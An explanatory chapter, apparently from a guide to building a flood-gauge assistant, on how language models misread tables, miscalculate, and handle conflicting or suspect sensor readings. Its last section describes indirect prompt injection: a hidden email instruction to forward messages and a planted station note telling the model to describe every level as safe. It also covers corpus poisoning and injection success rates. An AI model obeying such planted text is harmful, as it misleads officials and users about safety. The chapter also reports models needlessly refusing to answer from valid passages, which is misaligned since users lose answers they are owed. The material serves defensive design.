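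The order in which software writes out a table also affects which mistakes a model makes. In a table written row by row, the headings appear once at the top, so the model has to match each value to its heading by position. In a table written column by column, each heading is next to its values, but the model has to work out which values belong to the same row. In *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026) gave three small models the same 256-value tables written both ways.

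| Table shape | More accurate order | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 64 rows, 4 columns | Row by row | 42–54 percentage points |
| 4 rows, 64 columns | Column by column | 35–59 percentage points |

A day of gauge readings has 96 rows and only a few columns, so the model should be given it row by row. Most of the wrong answers were real values from elsewhere in the table. When one model read the wide table row by row, it chose a value from the right row 69% of the time but from the right column only 4% of the time. At the footbridge, a similar error might give the 13:15 level, 2.72 m, as the level at 14:15. A check that only looked for 2.72 somewhere in the data would miss this error, so the check must match the value to its time.

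Larger models may make this mistake less often. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that a model could find and copy the right column among up to 60 others with little or no loss of accuracy. *MMTU* (2025) reports that most frontier models at the time could find a single planted fact in long prose every time. But that is weak evidence that they can find the right value in a month of readings, because prose has no rows and columns to mix up.

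Questions about a series often need more than one value. *TS-Skill* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 3,000 multiple-choice questions about synthetic series with realistic dates and times. Some ask about overall patterns, some ask about a particular moment or period, and others require counting or comparing across several periods. The scores below are a form of F1, and random guessing scores about 0.25.

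| System | Overall patterns | One moment or period | Several periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 with statistical tools | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

For most systems without tools, comparing several periods was the hardest task. GPT-5.4 with tools was the best at it, but its score fell to 0.49 when the question also required choosing the right time scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.63 on those questions. Claude and GPT-4o also had a line chart of each series, which may have helped them find particular moments. The series were cleaner than real sensor data, which have gaps and noise.

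*CaTS-Bench* (2025) includes an example of a model misdescribing data it had been given. The model wrote that an index had "increased steadily", although the index dipped in 2014 and declined after 2017. It also gave the correct peak value, 102.48, but placed it in 2018 instead of 2017. A similar mistake about when the river peaked could make the duty officer think a rising river was falling.

### Arithmetic by the model and by code

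Models that can prove difficult theorems still make mistakes in long sums. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading 2025 models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most models already made some errors at 20 digits. Most errors came from carrying incorrectly or misaligning the digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when it could run code.

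River levels have three digits, so a current model will seldom get 3.10 − 2.84 wrong. But when a small model does make an arithmetic error, the result may look plausible. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems, and the models got 25–61% of them right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. An error of that size in a level of 3.08 m would be about 3 cm, more than the 2 cm left below the limit at 16:15.

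Counting through a long record is a more serious weakness. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) asked how many times a software agent had run a particular command. Qwen3-32B answered 3.7% of these questions correctly by reading the record, while a system that counted with code answered 99.1% correctly.

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, found a similar gap with frontier models. They asked the models 27 questions about an invented company, such as what percentage of customers in each class had an open urgent support request. Answering that one required matching 250 customers with 3,000 requests. The table gives the number of correct answers.

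| Model | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 1 |

Without code, the models also had to page through thousands of records, so the gap reflects the difficulty of reading them as well as doing the arithmetic. Each model tried each question only once, but the difference for the two strongest models is too large to be due to chance.

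Code can't account for records it doesn't receive. *User as Code* (Li, 2026) tested systems on questions that required a total across a person's history, such as the number of trips abroad in a year. Systems that searched for the most relevant records answered 6–43% of the questions correctly, because they retrieved only a few records at a time. A model with all the records and the ability to run Python answered every question correctly.

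The code must also calculate the right thing. In *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, the system that counted with code got only 30.6% of answers right when asked how many commands had ended in an error, and its plan for the calculation was correct in 22.2% of cases. Gruenbaum and colleagues found that running code didn't help GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 when the answer depended on a fact that no question or document stated. A program that finds the river's highest level for the month will return a false spike from a faulty sensor unless someone has programmed it to exclude readings with a bad quality flag.

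A programmer can therefore write and test the calculations for common questions in advance, and the model can work from the results. *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026) gives some support for this. When two open models received the exact total they needed, they reasoned from it correctly in 93% and 100% of 3,969 tasks. *TableRouter* (2026) selects evidence for each question instead of relying on the model to read a whole table. On two tables of more than 100,000 rows, it answered 47–61% of 72 questions correctly, compared with 26–33% for the best alternatives.

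| The officer's question | What the software puts in the context |
|---|---|
| "Can the bridge stay open?" | The latest record, the rate of rise, the margin below 3.10 m and the projected time of 16:25 |
| "How much has it risen today?" | The first and latest readings with their times, and the difference between them |
| "Is this the highest it has been this month?" | The month's highest valid reading with its time, the latest reading, and the number of readings missing |

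SAGE also leaves the calculations to its database. The model's explanation of the result still needs care, because when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, its remaining errors came from not running it or from copying the result incorrectly. Software can insert the few figures that decide whether the bridge stays open (the level, time and margin) directly into the reply, so that the model writes only the words around them.

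## When a reading contradicts what the model expects

Suppose the footbridge gauge's 15:20 batch gives 2.93 m for 15:00 and 3.56 m for 15:15. The river had been rising 3 cm every 15 minutes, and now it appears to have risen 63 cm in the same time. A dam of fallen branches upstream may have given way, in which case people should already be off the bridge. Or something may have knocked the gauge. The record looks the same in both cases, with the right station, a recent time and the right unit.

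A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between retrieved data and a model's parametric knowledge. For a settled fact, the model may already have an answer. For a live reading, it has only a rough expectation, such as how fast a river of a given size usually rises. In both cases, it can dismiss a true but unusual value or repeat a false one.

### Altering the retrieved value by degrees

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both errors in six models of the time. They asked 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and supplied a document containing the answer with each question. They then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts, multiplying quantities by 0.1 to 10 and changing names slightly, significantly or comically.

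| Model | Followed the document when only the model's own answer was right | Kept its own answer when only the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |

Repeating a false value was by far the more common error, but the further a value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. For example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It accepted the document's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, and kept its own answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had given their own answer a high probability.

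That pattern helps when the unusual value is a misprint, but it is dangerous during a real flood, because a true reading of 3.56 m is as far from the expected 2.96 m as a false one. Wu and colleagues did not test surprising true values separately, but their results suggest that a model is most likely to dismiss a true value when it is surprising.

They also tried comparing how probable the model finds its answers with and without the document, and keeping the one that ranks higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4%. Errors from following a wrong document fell by about two-thirds, but errors from ignoring a correct one rose from 2.1% to 8.5%.

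### Tests that reward following the data

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) scored the same behaviour in the opposite way. In one question, about why a tree branch floats, the supplied text says that wood is magnetic. Because the prompt restricts the model to the supplied text, "wood is magnetic" counts as correct. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the original science questions correctly from memory, but gave the text's answer to only 47.5% when the text contradicted the facts. *ClashEval* would have counted many of the remaining answers as successes. A high score on either test is good news only if the live data resemble that test's data, which are deliberately false.

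Results also depend on how the false evidence is written. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies that seemed to contradict each other. In one, models kept their own answer 47% of the time when researchers only swapped a name in the text. In the other, researchers wrote fluent supporting evidence, and models followed it 96% of the time. Fluent writing is not a reliable sign that evidence is true, and a gauge record has none of the supporting prose used in the second study.

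A model can also dismiss a value by declining to answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 model configurations on passages that contained the answer. Nearly all declined to answer more often when the passage had counterfactual content. Phi-4's needless refusals rose from 8% to 24%, and those of the newer Gemma 4 31B from 9% to 13%. An assistant might likewise reply that it can't determine the river level when the gauge has just reported a flood.

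### Events after the model's training

In the tests described so far, the model often had a correct answer in memory. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) comes closer to live data, because about half of its 3,629 questions concern events after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A language model wrote a true passage and a false one for each question. The baseline prompt let the models use both the passage and their own knowledge. A second prompt, "Verify", told them to check whether the passage was reliable and then answer from it or abstain.

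| Model | False answers adopted, older events (baseline → Verify) | False answers adopted, newer events | Correct answers from true passages, newer events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43% → 75% | 92% → 91% | 87% → 78% |
| o4-mini | 34% → 87% | 81% → 94% | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% → 87% | 93% → 89% | 83% → 63% |

With the baseline prompt, the six models tested adopted 72–94% of the false answers about newer events. GPT-5.1 had rejected more than half of the false answers about older events, so it seems to have relied on memory rather than an ability to spot false passages.

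The Verify prompt made results worse on older events because it gave the passage priority as well as requiring a check. On newer events it reduced false answers in some models, but all six gave fewer right answers when the passage was true. Sensor readings pose the same difficulty as these news questions. If a false value is plausible and the model has nothing to compare it with, rereading it won't expose the error.

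### Judging the source

The model can also consider where a value came from. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, using nearly 670,000 trials with 13 models. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the teacher-to-pupil ratio in Angola in 1984, then told it that a named news site had given a figure and asked again. The figure was the true value multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3, and the 132 sites ranged from reliable to unreliable.

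| First answer | What the model did next | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept it | 28.3% |
| Right | Gave it up | 8.2% |
| Wrong | Moved towards the truth | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Moved away from the truth | 22.1% |
| Wrong | Did not move | 20.1% |

A model that took account of the source would change its answer more for a reliable site. The models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 on how closely their changes followed a site's reliability, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were tiny. Larger and newer models were better at telling helpful claims from harmful ones, but no better at using the source. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers but scored only 0.03 for its use of the source.

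When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to rate each site's reliability before answering again, the ratings agreed moderately with established ones (0.41). But the models made little use of these ratings in their new answers, as the link between a site's actual reliability and how much the answer changed rose only to 0.09.

The test is somewhat harsh. About four in five of the figures were false by design, so the shares in the table do not represent ordinary searches, and a site with high standards in general may be no better than others on Angolan schools. Still, a builder should not expect a model to give an official gauge more weight than a local blog merely because the context names both. Software can instead select which sources reach the model.

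What the user says can also conflict with a sensor reading. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) provides the closest evidence on models dismissing a correct reading. It tested four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, giving them motion-sensor data that indicated one activity, such as walking, and a user's statement claiming another, such as sitting at a desk. The sensor was right, but the models chose the user's version 89–100% of the time on these tasks.

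The effect was weaker when the sensor data were easier to interpret, so "3.56 m above gauge zero" should fare better than a list of acceleration figures. The researchers' remedy, which adjusts the model's internal activity, raised accuracy from almost zero to 22–28%, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options. If the duty officer writes "it looked fine when I crossed", software should make sure the gauge reading still appears in the reply. But a level the officer has read off the gauge board is a second measurement and deserves real weight.

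### Following the data or weighing it

Researchers disagree about how a model should treat data that conflict with what it learned in training. One approach is to train it always to follow the data, because they are usually newer and a person can trace an error to a particular record, whereas a model's reasons for rejecting data are hard to inspect.

In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built 99,094 training examples for this purpose. Their software takes a question and a passage, finds the name, date or number that answers the question, and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type. The replacement becomes the correct answer. In one example, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes in 1858 to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette. A model can answer correctly only by following the passage, so training on these examples should reward it for doing so.

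The contribution is the dataset and the software that made it, which are not evidence of how well training on the examples works. Only about 8% of the examples replace a plain number. Some of the examples are absurd, such as one that has a singer born in "Amritsar, Illinois". An audit of 200 examples found that all had the intended substitution, but it did not check whether the passages made sense. Training on these examples might therefore teach a model to ignore implausibility that could reveal a faulty reading.

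The other approach has the model weigh the data against what it remembers. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, do this with Intent-Guided Decoding, which adjusts the model's choices as it writes. At each step the system compares three sets of probabilities for the next piece of text. One comes from the user's ordinary prompt, one from a prompt to follow the retrieved text, and one from prompts to answer from memory. It combines them as

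*p*final ∝ *p*user × (*p*context / *p*memory)^λ

A positive λ moves the answer towards the retrieved text, and a negative λ moves it towards the model's memory. If the retrieved text makes a word four times as likely as memory does, λ = −0.5 halves that word's weight. λ stays near zero when the two sources agree. Its sign depends on which source predicts more confidently and on what the user asked for. The system starts with a 90% preference for the text in "strict" mode and a 30% preference in "truth" mode.

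Before any of this, a filter picks out clear cases, which the model answers directly from memory. A case is clear if the memory prompts mostly agree, the memory answer is at least three times as likely as the text's answer under those prompts, and the text's answer is not the more likely one under the ordinary prompt.

These are the results for one of the five models, Qwen2.5-14B, in truth mode:

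| Test | Memory alone | Ordinary retrieval | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| False text (ConflictBank) | 61% | 12% | 55% |
| False text (NQ-Swap) | 92% | 42% | 77% |
| False text (CounterFact) | 93% | 36% | 89% |
| Correct text, average of three tests | 45% | 86% | 81% |

The ordinary system was also warned that the text might be misleading, but it mostly followed the text anyway. Intent-Guided Decoding recovered much of what the model remembered, but lost about five points when the text was correct. In strict mode, it followed the text more closely than the ordinary system did, so the same model can either draw on its memory or follow the text. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

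Jin and colleagues note that the correction can recover only information stored in the model. The model may store a river's usual level, but not today's, so in truth mode the system could change a flood reading to something closer to normal.

Each approach has a side effect. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* that methods for improving factual accuracy can make a model overconfident in its memory and less faithful to its context. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, training models on more examples of answering from a passage led them to invent more answers when the passage was inadequate, while training them on more examples of abstaining led to more needless refusals.

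How the model should handle the contradiction depends on the source. If a sensor feed is authenticated, meaning software has confirmed that the record came from the agency's gauge, the model should report 3.56 m as the gauge's reading and never replace it with a figure that seems more likely. Authentication doesn't show that the gauge was working, but ordinary software can check that better than the model can.

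The assistant needs to weigh claims on open web pages against other evidence, since anyone can publish a page and many are out of date. The model's memory is a useful check on settled facts, but *FutureBench* found that it isn't for recent events, so for those the assistant needs to compare independent pages. Someone may also falsify a page or a feed, which requires other defences.

### Why the reading alone cannot settle the matter

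Suppose the gauge's archive and repair log show that a real jump of this size occurs in 1 in 2,000 readings and a fault produces the same jump in 1 in 500. In 100,000 readings there would be 50 real jumps and 200 caused by faults, so the chance that any one jump is real is 50/250, or 20%.

Now suppose software also checks a neighbouring gauge. That gauge jumps too in 90% of real rises, but in only 1% of faults.

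| | Real jumps | Faults | Chance that the jump is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All jumps at the footbridge | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| The neighbouring gauge also jumps | 45 | 2 | 96% |
| The neighbouring gauge does not jump | 5 | 198 | 2.5% |

The footbridge record is identical in all three rows. However well a model reasoned from that record, it could not do better than estimating a 20% chance that the jump is real, and it could reach that estimate only if someone had also told it how often this gauge fails. A model trained always to follow the data would be wrong about four jumps in five, while one that dismissed every unlikely jump would miss all 50 real ones, which the town installed the gauge to catch. Even a 20% chance is serious, because a real jump would put the water 46 cm above the closing limit.

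The 96% depends on the gauges failing independently. If they share a transmitter, a single fault can affect both. If the neighbouring gauge also jumped in 30% of faults, the probability would be only 43%. A rise may take hours to reach the footbridge from the Mill Lane gauge, ten miles upstream, so software must compare the footbridge reading with an earlier one from Mill Lane.

### Sensor faults and the checks that find them

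*Tureis* (2026), a study of sensors in smart homes, defines five common faults in sensor data. The examples and checks here apply its definitions to the footbridge.

| Fault | At the footbridge | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier: one isolated odd reading | 3.56 m between readings of 2.93 m and 2.99 m | The next reading |
| Spike: several readings with a sudden steep change | The level climbs 60 cm in half an hour and drops back | A neighbouring gauge |
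| Stuck-at: no change for longer than expected | Weed holds the reading at 2.84 m while the river rises | A check for unchanging values, or a second sensor |
| High noise: unusually large variation | Readings swing by 10 cm from one to the next | The spread of recent readings |
| Drift: a slow, growing error | The gauge reads 1 cm lower each month | Regular comparison with the gauge board |

A check on the size of a reading or how fast it changes would miss a gauge that is stuck or slowly drifting, because each value looks normal. At a bridge, these are probably the more dangerous faults, since they can make a rising river look safe.

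To catch sudden changes, software can forecast each reading and test how far the actual reading is from the forecast. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the standard method, which for a single sensor divides the squared difference by the variance expected when everything is working. With a forecast of 2.96 m and a typical error of 3 cm, the 15:15 reading is off by 0.60 m and scores (0.60/0.03)² = 400. A working gauge on a steadily rising river would score above about 6.6 only once in 100 readings.

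The textbook uses such a limit to reject gross outliers, which suits a robot that receives many readings a second. On a river, the limit would also reject a genuine surge, so the bridge software should keep the reading and mark it as suspect. The book also suggests tracking each sensor's average score to detect slow deterioration, and giving more weight to the more reliable of two sensors without discarding the other. These suggestions are easier to apply to the bridge.

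The agency's quality flag may not be updated in time to help. If a person has to review each reading, the flag at 15:20 will still be "not checked", which is no reason to treat 3.56 m as good or bad.

### Acting on a suspect reading

Models don't reliably notice bad values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks and interfered with one tool result in each trial. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number altered by 20–60%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials when nothing was wrong. Instructing the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

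Even a warning may not be enough. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked seven open models how many records in a catalogue met certain conditions. The catalogue service sometimes returned a wrong count without reporting an error. Separate software detected this by running extra queries and checking that the counts added up. For example, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total.

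| What happened after a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| Software warned the model | 70.1% |
| Software warned the model, which could answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Software withheld the count | 1.7% |

The models' answers often mentioned the warning but still contained the wrong number. Allowing the models to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers on average, but the rate still ranged from 0% to 59% across models. When the software withheld bad counts, the rate of wrong answers for three frontier models, all versions of GPT-5.6, fell from 70.2% to 0.5%.

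Withholding was safe there because the sums proved that the count was wrong. When a check could itself be mistaken, Dip and colleagues warn the model instead of withholding the data. River software can likewise withhold an impossible level, such as 35.6 m or one below the riverbed, but the officer needs to see a reading of 3.56 m, which is only unlikely. Since models handle warnings unevenly, the software should add the warning directly to the reply and block any statement that the bridge can stay open. It should do the same after a sudden unexplained fall, because a suspect low reading can't show that the bridge is safe.

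| Evidence at 15:20 | Reply |
|---|---|
| The neighbouring gauge shows a matching jump | "The footbridge gauge read 3.56 m at 15:15, 0.46 m above the closing level. A neighbouring gauge shows a similar rise, so the reading is probably right." |
| The neighbouring gauge shows no jump | "The footbridge gauge read 3.56 m at 15:15, but this reading is suspect. It is 0.63 m higher than 15 minutes earlier, and a neighbouring gauge shows no such rise. I can't confirm that the river is below 3.10 m. Check the gauge board now." |
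| No neighbouring reading is available | "The footbridge gauge read 3.56 m at 15:15, 0.63 m higher than 15 minutes earlier. I have no second reading to confirm this, and it may be a fault or a real surge. Check the gauge board now." |

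## Tampered data and instructions hidden in retrieved text

An attacker may also try to make the assistant give a wrong answer, and retrieval makes this easier. When the model answers from memory, the attacker would have to influence its training or the conversation itself. But anyone who can change a source the model retrieves from can change its answer, without touching the model or the town's software.

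| Attack | What the attacker must be able to change | Possible result at the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| False value | The gauge, its transmissions or the agency's database | The record shows 2.92 m when the river is at 3.08 m |
| False document | Any page or file that the assistant's search covers | A page gives the closing level as 3.60 m instead of 3.10 m |
| Indirect prompt injection | Any text that reaches the model | A note in the station record tells the model to leave out warnings |

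### False values

A falsified reading can look normal. Suppose someone with access to the agency's database makes the river appear to rise by 1 cm every 15 minutes after 14:15, when it is really rising by 3 cm. The 16:15 record then shows 2.92 m, while the true level is 3.08 m. The station number, time, unit and quality flag all look right, and the level never jumps between readings. Even under the safer maximum-age rule, which allows for a rise of 0.30 m an hour, the assistant can use this reading until 16:32, seven minutes after the river reaches the closing level at 16:25.

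Checks designed for accidental faults are weaker against tampering because an attacker can choose values that pass them. A repair log doesn't show how often someone will falsify a gauge's readings. Anyone who controls the agency's database can also alter the neighbouring gauge's readings.

The model is unlikely to notice the false 2.92 m either, since it is only 5% too low. Models in Kraishan's tests often missed plausible wrong values, some of them off by 20–60%.

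### Poisoned collections

An attacker who can't alter the official record may still be able to add a false document to the collection that the assistant searches, which researchers call corpus poisoning. Only a few passages reach the model, so a page that closely resembles the user's question can displace a genuine source, and the model then can't use that source. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) gives the example of a page that repeats terms from a scientific question and adds misleading text. The page's author can influence the model's evidence this way without being able to change the question or the search software.

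The paper also examines how retrieval failures increase as the attacker knows more about users' questions. At the footbridge, an attacker can easily guess the question, since nearly everyone will ask whether the bridge is open.

A poisoned document has to rank highly, steer the answer and avoid detection, and *SilentRetrieval* (2026) describes a persistent trade-off among the three. Some methods that are good at steering answers produce text so unnatural that a simple filter can catch it. *GuardRAG* (2026) proposes filtering passages after the search and before the model uses them. But a poisoned sentence such as "The footbridge closes at 3.60 m" is short and ordinary, so a filter that looks for strange wording would probably let it through.

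All three papers concern collections of documents. A gauge lookup by station number doesn't rank passages, so a poisoned page can't displace the reading. But the page could still supply a false closing level if the assistant searched for one. If it gave 3.60 m instead of the true 3.10 m, a correct reading of 3.13 m would seem to leave 0.47 m to spare. The town should therefore store the closing level in its own software and never let the assistant look it up on the web.

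### Indirect prompt injection

Retrieved text appears in the model's context alongside the operator's instructions and the user's question. Software can label each part, but the model still has to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only use as information. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in retrieved content.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the instructions and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a particular victim.

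The bridge assistant has the same weakness if its station records include free-text notes. A note might contain an instruction to describe every level as safe, and the model could then report the correct level but give the wrong advice.

### Test results from 2026

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injection attempts, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so attacks succeeded about one-eighteenth as often. The test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker described in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the usual robustness tests. It also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so Astra may do less well against other kinds of attack.

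Attackers succeeded more often in an outside test. The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to redirect AI agents with planted instructions, then builds a fixed test from attacks that worked on several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, describe one of these competitions in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* An attack succeeds if the agent takes a harmful action, such as leaking private data or making an unauthorized payment.

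The figures below estimate the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Those for the earlier version come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, and the rest from the Fable 5.1 and Astra cards.

| Model | Earlier version (1,130 attacks) | Later version (about 1,800 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
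| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |

Most of the attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 were in scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen. In scenarios with tool calls, which are closest to a gauge lookup, 0.0% of attacks succeeded. That is encouraging, but the test counts harmful actions, so it would not show whether an injected note can make a model misreport a river level.

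Both companies have since released newer models, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), both published in November. Builders should look for injection results for the exact version they use.

### Why these rates do not form a ranking

Even within one version of the Gray Swan test, the models were tested under different conditions. Anthropic's models ran with their ordinary safety filters but no special protection against injection, while OpenAI submitted a version of Astra with safeguards on. Other companies' models may have had extra protection. Models that took part in the competitions also tend to score worse because people tailored their attacks to them, and Anthropic leaves such models out of its later comparison for that reason.

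Comparisons across tests are much less reliable. The three GPT-5.6 models rank differently on each of three tests. The first row is from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers an August update. The second row converts scores that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports for an older test, which the company has since retired.

| Attack success rate | Sol | Terra | Luna |
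|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's indirect injection tests | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| OpenAI's older test of search and function calls | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Gray Swan, earlier version, 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Luna is the most resistant of the three in the first row and the least resistant in the other two.

The rows differ partly because the number of attempts differs, but adjusting for that doesn't reconcile the tests. If each attempt against Astra had a 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3.1% of the time. Gray Swan's estimate was higher, at 8.5%, because it used different attacks in different situations.

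OpenAI also planted a message board in a browsing task and filled it with improper instructions, such as requests to disclose private information. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of trials and Astra in none. Sol's failure rate is 3.77% or 52% depending on the test, and neither figure predicts how it would handle a particular town's web pages.

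Anthropic's results vary just as much. Its Fable 5.1 card includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns by attacking earlier Claude models in the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. One version of Shade succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5. A stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 90.93% against Opus 5, making Opus 5 the more vulnerable of the two. Anthropic considers these conditions generous to the attacker, since real attackers seldom know the exact setting or get 200 tries.

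Most of those failures came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests had passed much of the work. Every successful attack by the stronger Shade came through that model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly. Builders should therefore test the whole service, because the model that reads the retrieved text may not be the one they chose.

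### Low rates and many attempts

Suppose the town opens the assistant to residents, and it reads a local news page as well as the gauge. During a flood, 1,000 people ask about the bridge. If someone has planted an instruction on that page, every question becomes an attempt. At a success rate of *p* per attempt, the expected number of successes in *n* attempts is *np*, which for 0.21% and 1,000 attempts is about two. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

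1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.9979^1000 ≈ 88%

At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 3.77%, about 38 people would get an answer that the attacker had influenced.

Real attempts are not independent. In the earlier Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 38% of cases, but the measured figure was 20.0%, probably because successes cluster in a few weak scenarios while others resist almost every attack. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide for a service that handles the same question all day. The planted note might fail with all 1,000 residents or work with hundreds, and an attacker who can try several notes will keep the one that works.

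Most retrieved pages contain no attack, so the 0.21% also doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary question goes wrong. But the rate is unlikely to reach zero. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. A builder should plan for some attacks to succeed and limit what they can achieve.

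### Defences and their gaps

Most defences against injection do not protect against plausible false numbers. A model that ignored every planted instruction would still report 2.92 m, because the false record contains no instructions.

| Defence | Effect on injected instructions | Effect on a plausible false number |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated feed | Keeps out text from anyone but the agency | Reveals changes made after the agency signed the record |
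| Numeric fields only | Leaves no room for an instruction | None |
| Separating data from instructions | Lowers the success rate | None |
| Screening retrieved text | Lowers the success rate | None |
| Limits on actions | Limits the damage | None |
| List of approved sources | Reduces the number of people who can supply text | Reduces the number of people who can supply a figure |
| Comparison with an independent source | Little | Can reveal the error |

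An authenticated feed usually relies on a digital signature. The agency's software calculates a code from the record and a secret key, and the town's software checks the code with a matching public key. If anyone changes 3.08 to 2.92 along the way, the check fails. The signature has to cover the observation time and station number as well as the level. Otherwise an attacker could attach a new time to an old reading or relabel a reading from the upstream Mill Lane gauge. An old record resent unchanged still passes, so the software also needs the maximum-age rule. If someone tampers with the gauge or alters the database before the agency signs the record, the agency will sign the false level and the check will still pass.

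Restricting data to numeric fields is the simplest protection against injection. The software accepts a number for the water level, a timestamp, a known station number and a quality flag from a fixed list, and discards any notes. This works well for gauge readings but not for a flood warning written in prose.

When the assistant must read prose, the builder can separate data from instructions by labeling the retrieved text as data, but this relies on the model's training to treat it that way. A stronger method is to give the text to a model that has no tools and can return only a few fixed fields, which ordinary software then checks. An instruction hidden in the text can't make that model send a message, but it can still cause the model to return the wrong number.

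Screening software can inspect retrieved text for anything that looks like a planted instruction. Anthropic's version cut the success rate of the stronger version of Shade against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%. But with 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, Shade still succeeded at least once in 36, compared with 38 without screening. Screening is therefore more useful against an attacker who gets only a few tries.

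Anthropic combines screening with software that blocks dangerous actions. In a browser test, this reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.64% of attempts to none in 1,100. If those attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, at 95% confidence. The test also used a fixed set of attacks that Anthropic had developed against an older model, so a new attack might succeed more often.

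Blocking an assistant's actions protects an inbox or a bank account better than it protects the duty officer, because the bridge assistant can do harm just by wrongly saying "The bridge can stay open". The officer cannot tell from that sentence alone whether it is true. Still, the assistant should have permission only to read gauge data, so that injected text cannot make it change the closing level or message residents.

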